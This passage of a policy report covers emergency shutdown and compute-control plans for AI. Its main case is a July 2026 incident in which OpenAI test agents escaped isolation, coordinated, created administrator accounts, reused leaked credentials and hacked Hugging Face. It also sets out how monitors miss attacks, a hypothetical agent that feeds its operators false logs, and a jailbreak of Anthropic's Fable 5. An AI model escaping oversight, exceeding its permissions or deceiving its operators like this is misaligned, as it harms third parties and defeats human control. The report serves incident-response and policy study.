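# Emergency plans for shutting down, throttling and reallocating AI computing capacity

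## What an emergency plan must cover and who controls the computers

An emergency plan for AI computing capacity sets out who may stop, slow or move the work of large computers when an AI system gets out of control or computing capacity suddenly runs short. This capacity, known in the field as compute, consists mostly of specialized chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers and join them into clusters, which are groups of chips networked so fast that they work as one machine. For decades, electricity companies have decided in advance whom to disconnect in a shortage, and telephone networks have had plans to put emergency callers first. Most of the equivalent for AI has been written down but not put into practice, and the best-documented test of any part of it took place in July 2026.

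### The July 2026 incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to a system of autonomous AI agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with software tools so that they can take actions as well as write text. The company did not yet know which model the agents ran on. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own.

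OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The most active was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they escaped this isolation, exchanged messages and searched other companies' computers for the test answers. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later counted roughly 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 that had exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

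The details most relevant to an emergency plan are when people noticed the problem and what they could then switch off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team saw some of the messaging and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know what it meant. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the test and, according to OpenAI's technical report, advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI took that service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents were on the internet again, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as an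 ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until July 19, after another alert, and did not connect them with the break-in until July 20.

By then Hugging Face had long since ended the attack on its systems, without knowing whose model was behind it. The last recorded action came on July 13, after the company's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face also closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But it couldn't stop the agents, which kept running at OpenAI for six more days and in that time gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

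OpenAI carried out the shutdown in stages. On July 20 the company blocked the test from running anywhere and cut the research environment's outbound network access. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware). On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the main research model and its derivatives, which seems slightly inconsistent with the earlier report that all work had stopped. On July 29 it shut down another saved version it had since found, which few people had been using.

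Ten days passed between the alert and the end of the last known copy, though the danger fell sharply on the second day, when network access ended. Still, this was about as easy as such an emergency could be, because one company owned the model, ran it on computers it controlled and wanted it stopped.

Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. In those cases an outside vendor had left internet access open by mistake. On July 23 Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order.

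### Two kinds of emergency

In a containment emergency, the hazard is an AI system that somebody has to stop. The extreme case is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, takes this definition from the research organization RAND. It distinguishes loss of control from deliberate misuse and ordinary breakdowns because in both of those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

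Whether the July 2026 incident qualifies is debatable. Oversight failed for weeks and nobody intended the result, but OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs on any day, and the damage was modest. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems about right.

In a capacity emergency, the AI systems are working properly, but there isn't enough compute for everyone who needs it. A storm or a power shortage may have taken data centers out of service, or a public agency may suddenly need a great deal of computing for defense or disaster relief. Hugging Face faced a small version of this problem during its own incident. Its staff wanted AI models to read through more than 17,000 logged actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but those models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff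 then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on Hugging Face's own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face had lacked a usable model rather than chips, but its solution depended on having its own chips to run one on. It now advises other defenders to have a model vetted and ready before they need it.

A plan has to treat containment emergencies and capacity emergencies separately because they carry opposite risks. Missing a single running copy of a model can undo the rest of a containment effort, while shutting down anything unnecessarily makes a capacity shortage worse. A crude response to a containment emergency can also cause a capacity emergency. If officials close a whole data center to stop one model, every hospital or bank whose software runs there loses service too.

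Four kinds of action recur in both.

The effects of a shutdown depend heavily on what is shut down. In July OpenAI shut down a model, and its customers noticed nothing. Shutting down the cluster would have stopped every other job on those chips, and shutting down the data center would have stopped everything in the building, possibly including the work of companies unconnected to the incident.

Throttling means reducing the rate at which a system runs, or the computing capacity it may use, without stopping it. A developer might limit a suspect model to a tenth of its normal requests per minute while engineers investigate, or cut an agent from a thousand chips to a hundred. Legitimate users keep some service, but the suspect system also keeps running, so throttling is a poor choice once people are fairly sure that the danger is real.

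Rerouting means moving work from one data center or region to another, as when a cloud company shifts a hospital's records system from Virginia to Ohio because the Virginia site has lost power. Much of this happens automatically, which helps in a capacity emergency but can be dangerous in a containment emergency, because software that restarts failed jobs on other machines may restart a job that someone has just shut down.

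Reallocation means taking compute from one user or purpose and giving it to another. After the incident, OpenAI changed its own priorities by putting significantly more compute into monitoring its models' written reasoning and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Moving chips from a company's training run to a public health agency would be the same technical action but far harder legally.

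### Who holds which lever

Strong AI systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, so no single button can shut them down. Companies are experimenting with layers of defenses instead. Several parties control the means of shutting systems down, and each can see only part of what is going on.

The developer can stop its model precisely on any machines it controls, but not where somebody else holds the weights and runs the model themselves. For example, when Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the model's developer could not have switched it off there, even in an emergency.

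The cloud provider, which rents out computing capacity, can suspend a customer's account, end their jobs and block their network traffic. It normally knows who pays and how much capacity they use, but much less about what the software is doing. In the July incident, one agent took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. The customer or Modal could have closed the application, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had no direct control over it.

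The data center operator runs the building, including its power supply, cooling and locks. In a colocation data center, several firms lease space for their own machines, so the operator may never have dealt with the company whose model is causing the problem. One company can also fill all three roles, as Google does by developing models, renting out computers and running data centers.

Network carriers connect a data center to the internet. If all of them cut their connections, the computers inside keep running but can no longer communicate with the outside.

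The electric utility delivers power to the site and can disconnect it. The grid operator balances supply and demand across a region, mostly by instructing utilities and power plants. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, covers 13 states and Washington DC, including the cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. Utilities and grid operators treat a data center as a load, meaning a customer's demand for electricity. They can order curtailment, an instruction to draw less power. In a worse shortage, they can resort to load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid working. Rolling blackouts are one form of load shedding.

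Neither measure necessarily turns off a computer. Data centers have backup power, with batteries that last for minutes and generators that can run for hours or days. Data centers in Virginia relied on backup power in July 2026. Data centers also differ in ride-through, their equipment's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. A site with poor ride-through may disconnect from the grid without being ordered to and keep computing on its batteries.

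Government owns few of these switches. Mostly it has to order or persuade the people who do, or go to court.

Each party further down this chain has less precise control and knows less about what the computers are doing. A developer can stop one model and leave others running. A utility can cut power to a building, but sees only how many megawatts it uses. Those with the least precise control therefore depend on someone further up the chain to correctly identify which site to shut down.

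### Why a model can run in so many places

Training produces a model and inference runs the finished one, and the two need very different amounts of hardware. In training, chips process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and adjust the model's weights. The chips have to share those adjustments constantly, so developers prefer to put them in one place, on one very fast network. The resulting site is huge, uses a lot of electricity, and is hard to hide.

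A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the gap. For a model with N weights, training takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token, and writing one token afterwards takes about 2N. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. The training run then costs as much arithmetic as writing 45 trillion tokens would. An agent that writes 10 million tokens a day would need more than 12,000 years to get through that. (This leaves out the cost of reading, which for agents is considerable, but the conclusion survives a correction of ten or even a hundred times.)

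Memory sets the minimum size of an inference site, and a single server can be enough. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about twice that much memory. Copies of a model can answer separate requests without exchanging data, so a company can put one server in each of fifty cities. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

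Inference for a service with hundreds of millions of users fills very large data centers. But an emergency plan that lists only the biggest training sites, where the next model is being developed, could easily miss the place where the current one is misbehaving.

### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses from the cheapest and most precise to cutting the power, which they consider the costliest and least precise.

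| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, or the firm that deploys the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoking of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
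| 4. Facility shutdown | Data center operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is itself compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms must act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are a poor fit, untested or both |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

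The July incident is decent evidence about the top half of this table. Monitoring failed in both of the ways listed and in one that isn't. On June 27 the alert worked, but the competent people who investigated it decided to let the run continue. Revoking credentials failed much as predicted in the table. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5, but five days later an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. On July 20 responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created for themselves. Model shutdown worked, though slowly, because the copies that mattered were on machines that OpenAI controlled.

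The incident doesn't show how steps 4 to 6 would work, since nobody needed them, so Colgan and colleagues rely on an invented scenario for those steps. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in leased space at a colocation data center. The license gives the developer no way to switch off the adapted agent, which rules out step 3. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, which rules out step 2. It extracts payments that it labels as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

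No single part of this scenario is far-fetched after July, but the combination is harder to believe. The paper gives four reasons why the early steps might all fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control is gone. These failures would not have to coincide by bad luck, because a capable AI system could cause any of them on purpose by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise give the order.

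Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten thousand if their failures are independent, but perhaps close to one time in ten if a single cause can defeat them all. Estimating a plan's safety by multiplying small probabilities therefore assumes that the AI system isn't working against the plan, which is in doubt during a containment emergency.

### Could US officials cut the power in time?

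The central claim of the Brown paper, by Colgan and colleagues, is that no federal or state official could both quickly and lawfully cut power to an AI system, even if the government decided that the system was out of its operator's control and that only a power cut would stop it. If private firms won't act voluntarily, they argue, the realistic option is to go through the courts, and the grid is at best a weak backstop. They also argue that the legislators and experts now proposing reforms have concentrated on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how anyone would carry out the decision.

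Unplugging a rogue AI would be very hard, mostly for legal reasons, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. The people who wrote the power grid's rules did not have in mind an industrial site that needs to be disconnected urgently because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself somewhere else.

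This claim depends on the words "swiftly" and "within the law", since nobody disputes that a technician can open a breaker. It also excludes a civilization-threatening emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. It therefore applies to a middle range, where a system is dangerous enough that officials want the power off but not so dangerous that everyone stops asking who has the authority. Companies would probably cooperate in most such cases, as OpenAI did, and even in the invented scenario the data center operator could simply turn the machines off when someone explains the problem. The claim matters when the operator refuses, can't be found in time, or doesn't believe the caller, and nobody knows how often that would happen.

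The paper acknowledges two further limits. It covers only the domestic powers of US authorities, so it offers little on a model running in another country. It also covers only systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, though it concedes that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. The program that directs an agent can be tiny, and Hugging Face's intruder did move its control software from one public service to another. A large model is harder to move, because it is a terabyte of weights and needs expensive chips wherever it runs. Stopping the model still stops the agent if only the directing program has moved, but cutting power to the original computers is too late if the weights have moved too.

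That worst case requires a different kind of preparation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. For the impossible ones, it recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has less to attack. Emergency shutdown is for incidents where regaining control is costly but possible, and it works only if the total time to detect the problem, authorize a response and carry it out (including however long the generators last) is shorter than the time the system needs to set itself up elsewhere. In July 2026, detection alone took eleven days, counted from the day the agents got back onto the internet to the alert that finally led OpenAI to act.

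## Detecting an AI incident and deciding to act

OpenAI had warnings about its agents for weeks before it stopped them in July 2026, but the warnings didn't convince anyone who could stop the run that it was dangerous. Better monitoring alone wouldn't have fixed that. A plan also has to specify who gets the warnings and how sure that person must be before stopping something expensive.

### Where the first signal comes from

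The developer is usually best placed to detect an incident, because it can read what a model writes and see each action it takes. Before the incident, OpenAI ran automated monitors over many of its largest training runs and most of the work of its internal coding agents, but not over the security tests from which the agents escaped. The company later concluded that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had used the incident to improve those monitors' detection of this kind of behavior, however, so the test may overstate their effectiveness. The alert that led OpenAI to act, on July 19, came from ordinary cybersecurity monitoring, which had detected unusual activity involving login credentials. Even a monitor that covers everything will miss some incidents, partly because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately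 describe its goals, as Forlini notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A cloud provider can see its customers' accounts, network traffic and bills. An unexplained jump in a customer's spending is a familiar sign of a stolen account, but it could also be the first sign of an agent acquiring computers for itself. It could also mean that the customer has launched a popular product, so the provider has to ask the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a team that helps customers with security incidents, and its *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* sets out how to investigate one in an application built on generative AI. This is useful when the customer wants help, but less so when the customer is running the dangerous agent and doesn't know it or won't admit it. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang,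 Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest that compute providers, with help from the authorities, continuously watch their clusters for signs of an AI system copying itself.

Victims may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did. Its software uses language models to sort through security logs, and several weak signals together revealed the intruder. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement and the public. It couldn't contact the model's developer, because it didn't know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on one that anybody can download. A shared reporting channel would help victims who have good evidence but don't know which developer to send it to, because developers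 could compare the times and network addresses of an attack with their own records.

Governments will usually learn of an incident from someone else. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depends on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking. If a model's weights are public, there may be no monitoring at all. The paper recommends that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports and give developers' employees a protected way to raise concerns. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) looks at how the US government could improve its ability to detect AI threats. It draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare without knowing what will happen or when.

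A report to government helps only if it reaches an official who understands it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers channels between technical experts and policymakers essential, and warns that a completely improvised response to an AI crisis would probably take too long.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning.

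If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass between the first automated flag and the decision to pause. That is slow for software, but much better than in July.

The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want a run to continue, so doubt should lead to a pause. On June 27, the staff on call found an explanation for the alert and advised letting the run continue. The rule might not have changed the outcome that day, because people who are confident in a wrong explanation may also be confident that they have a false alarm. A lot depends on how strictly OpenAI interprets "conclusively". The company is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern,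 which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

As of August, this monitoring covered all tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks) that involved software tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it also covered all other use with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Pausing a test or a training run mostly hurts OpenAI itself, but interrupting a service that hospitals use could hurt others, so the same 30 minutes would feel very different to the person deciding.

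OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without human involvement. Whether that is wise depends heavily on how often the alarms are wrong.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, one of which is a real incident. Its monitor catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. On an average day, that produces about 1,000 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so any given alarm has about a 0.09% chance of being real.

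Even a monitor that caught every incident would still produce 1,000 false alarms for each true alarm, because real incidents are so rare. A 90% catch rate is also optimistic. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, according to Axios. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Those figures imply an average catch rate between 23% and 47%, though Anthropic had designed the attacks specifically for the test.

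Responders can't carefully investigate 1,000 alarms a day. If one responder spent the full 30 minutes on each, the company would need 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Responders would also be right to doubt each alarm, and that habit could lead them to dismiss the real one.

A second check greatly increases the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose a slower, more expensive monitor confirms 90% of the real incidents that reach it and rejects 99% of the false alarms. About ten false alarms and 0.81 true ones would remain each day, raising the chance that an alarm is real to about 7.5%. This is presumably why OpenAI's system has several stages and pages all three teams only for the most serious alerts. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but they may not. A harmless security test that triggers the first monitor could easily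 trigger the second, and a model that has learned to evade one may evade both.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real, p, is greater than C/H, where C is the loss that stopping causes whether or not the alarm is real, and H is the harm that stopping would avert if the alarm is real. This is because the expected benefit of stopping is p × H, which must exceed C.

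In a second invented example, shutting down a large cluster costs $200 million. The suspected incident would do $10 billion of harm if it were real, and the shutdown would prevent half of that, or $5 billion. Dividing $200 million by $5 billion gives 4%, so the shutdown is worth ordering if the probability that the incident is real is above 4%.

We can combine the two examples by assuming that the one real incident a day is as serious as this, although nearly all would be far smaller. An alarm from the first monitor has a 0.09% chance of being real, which is far too low to justify a $200 million shutdown. It would still justify any measure that averted the same harm for less than about $4 million, such as suspending one agent's session, which costs almost nothing. Once the second monitor has confirmed the alarm, the probability is 7.5%, which is high enough to justify the shutdown too.

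Under a graded response, weak evidence is enough to justify a minor, reversible step, while a more disruptive step needs stronger evidence. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The case for a graded response is weaker if the minor step doesn't work. For example, suspending one session prevents little harm if the agent has already passed its plans and passwords to a hundred other agents.

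Delay also makes a shutdown less effective. Suppose the second check takes so long that a shutdown would avert only a quarter of the harm. The threshold doubles to 8%, and the 7.5% alarm no longer justifies the shutdown. The company has learned more, but too late to make good use of it. It would do better to isolate or throttle the suspect system at once and investigate while the restrictions are in place.

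The same arithmetic is a reason to fix thresholds in advance. If a company stops whenever the probability reaches 4%, up to 24 out of 25 stops will be unnecessary. Few engineers would spend $200 million on those odds, especially if the last several stops were false alarms. If senior managers have already agreed to the figure, the engineer only has to judge the probability. That is still hard, and the harm estimate is uncertain too. If the shutdown would avert $1 billion instead of $5 billion, the threshold is 20%.

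The threshold for stopping also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the $5 billion harm would compare its $200 million cost of stopping with $500 million, and wait until it was 40% sure. Everyone else would want it to stop at 4%. This is probably the best argument for giving somebody outside the company a say in the decision.

### Who decides outside the company

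In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes legally requiring US developers to write a "national security case" before releasing one of the most capable general-purpose models. This would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose a national security risk. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Evidence that the model had done so would count as an incident, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

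Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if appropriate. Afterwards it could investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega borrows these elements from US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

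This regime would have done little about the July incident. The 24 hours start at discovery, and OpenAI's main problem was that discovery took so long. The proposal also covers publicly released models, but the model behind most of the attack was internal. Ortega mentions that developers could write national security cases for internal use as well, and after July that looks like the more important part of the proposal.

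Existing deadlines for reporting incidents vary, as Zhang and colleagues describe. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Agents that can spread through a company's systems in a weekend will often have done so before the slower reports are due, so those reports are mainly useful for investigating incidents and warning others.

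Gruetzemacher focuses more on what happens after detection, which that framework leaves out, and sorts catastrophic incidents into three severity classes. Class 0 calls for local measures, up to disrupting a single data center. Class 1 justifies significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 justifies a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, even though this would harm perhaps billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medical care.

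Who decides depends on the cause as well as the class. If people are losing control because many automated systems are interacting too fast to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, people should authorize each step, at a higher level each time, and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Class 2 needs the highest political authority and extremely high confidence. The threshold formula supports this, since officials would have to be more than 50% sure if cutting the power did half as much harm as it averted. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, but concedes that high confidence may not come quickly.

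The classes are less helpful in the first hour. Gruetzemacher defines them by the response an incident merits, which the people in charge are still trying to work out. The cause may be unclear too. In the July incident, nobody planned the agents' cooperation, which fits the accidental type, but the agents also found new ways around OpenAI's controls after it had closed the old ones. A sensible official could have classified the incident either way, or decided that it fell outside the scheme because it was too easy to stop.

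China is extending its emergency system for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics to cover AI. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs monitoring and prevention.

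In September 2025 a national standards committee adopted a guide for companies that provide generative AI services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the guide calls on providers to prepare plans for different kinds of incident, set up automatic alerts, report incidents at level 3 or above immediately and form a dedicated response team. A December 2024 draft graded incidents into four levels by their effect on operations and data, the business losses and the harm to society, according to Digital Policy Alert. Those criteria seem better suited to measuring damage than to catching a dangerous system before it causes harm.

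Zhang and colleagues find that China's current AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want the rules to cover catastrophes too. Their main proposal is that regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. In an emergency, developers would restrict access to the model, and compute providers would cut off the hardware it needs to spread.

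Chinese regulators have shown that they can move quickly on a smaller problem. After companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. Restricting who may install a program is much easier than finding and stopping one that is already spreading.

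| Scheme | What triggers a decision | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A top-priority alert that staff can't show to be false | OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | OpenAI's own policy since August 2026 |
| Ortega's incident regime | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | The developer reports; a government agency coordinates containment | Proposal |
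| Gruetzemacher's classes | The severity and cause of the incident | Automatic circuit breakers, or officials at progressively higher levels | Proposal |
| China's 2025 guide | An incident's severity level | The provider activates its plan and reports serious incidents at once | Adopted as guidance |

Only OpenAI's rule sets both a deadline for deciding and a default action if nobody can decide in time. But everyone who decides under it works for OpenAI, which would lose money by stopping.

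### The objection to fixed thresholds

Fixed thresholds can only cover incidents that somebody has imagined. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose warning levels from 0 to 5 for the overall danger, similar to the terrorism threat levels some governments publish. They acknowledge that future systems may escape control in ways nobody foresaw. They also warn that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in use at scale, and there may be too little time left to react.

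An official using this table could have defended rating the July incident, which happened five months after publication, as either Level 1 or Level 4. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and the agents were taking part in a controlled test. Level 4 covers measurable harm, or three or more warning signs in a single case. The agents broke into another company, gained unauthorized access, coordinated to get around human control and pursued a goal that nobody had given them.

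This objection works well against long lists of specific triggers, but less well against deciding the response in advance. Under OpenAI's rule, a serious alert that staff can't explain within 30 minutes is reason enough to pause. They don't need to recognize the type of incident, although something still has to set off the alert. Ortega's definition also leaves room for events nobody predicted, since these can still contradict a claim that a model is safe. A plan can also let a named person order cheap, reversible steps on a hunch, and reserve numerical thresholds for shutdowns that would cost millions.

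Until recently, there were usually no set thresholds for acting on an AI incident. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without them, the decision falls to whoever is on call. That person will have seen many false alarms and will know that a shutdown is very expensive.

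## Emergency powers the United States already has

Officials need legal authority to order an AI system stopped, but Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. The government therefore has to use powers that Congress wrote for other problems. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn its two strongest models from every customer in the world. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that neither that withdrawal nor Hugging Face's defense of its own systems a month later rested on a law about AI.

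### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked it from answering requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the Treasury secretary, according to *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*.

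On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of a copy of the letter.

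The order didn't bar Americans from using either model, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A foreign person, for this purpose, is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have worked either, because it would have missed a Canadian engineer in Seattle and cut off an American in Toronto. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody and left its older ones running. It had 90 minutes to do this, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

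The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks also said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

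That evidence comes from Anthropic's testing of its own product, but it is specific, and the government has published nothing comparable. The White House also said that the model had reached a foreign entity tied to the Chinese government, which a source close to the company disputes. If the White House's claim is true, it would be a much better reason for an export control than the bypass.

### Eighteen days without the models

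Customers abroad lost access without warning and had nobody in their own country to appeal to. Governments and competitors concluded that depending on American AI was risky. Sakana, a Japanese AI lab, advertised a new model as free of export-control risk, according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use models with public weights so that they would keep control of their AI.

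The order complicated plans in Alberta, Canada, to sell computing power fueled by the province's natural gas. Graeme Harrison, who runs a Calgary investment fund, wrote that it made the largest training sites outside the United States less attractive, because Washington could bar the use of whatever they produced. This was one investor's reaction in the first week, and it may have faded after the models came back. But there is now a documented precedent, relevant to any foreign hospital or utility that relies on an American model, of users losing access to one on a Friday evening.

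That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who could restore access, by what criteria and on what timeline. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

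Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. A June 26 letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The partners included organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which perhaps had the best claim to an exemption but had waited two weeks for one. The letter didn't mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 a second letter ended the license requirement for both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

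By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks as a reason for lifting the restrictions, according to DW.

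The order worked quickly as an emergency stop, but reversing it took 18 days, partly because nobody had decided in advance what Anthropic would have to prove.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

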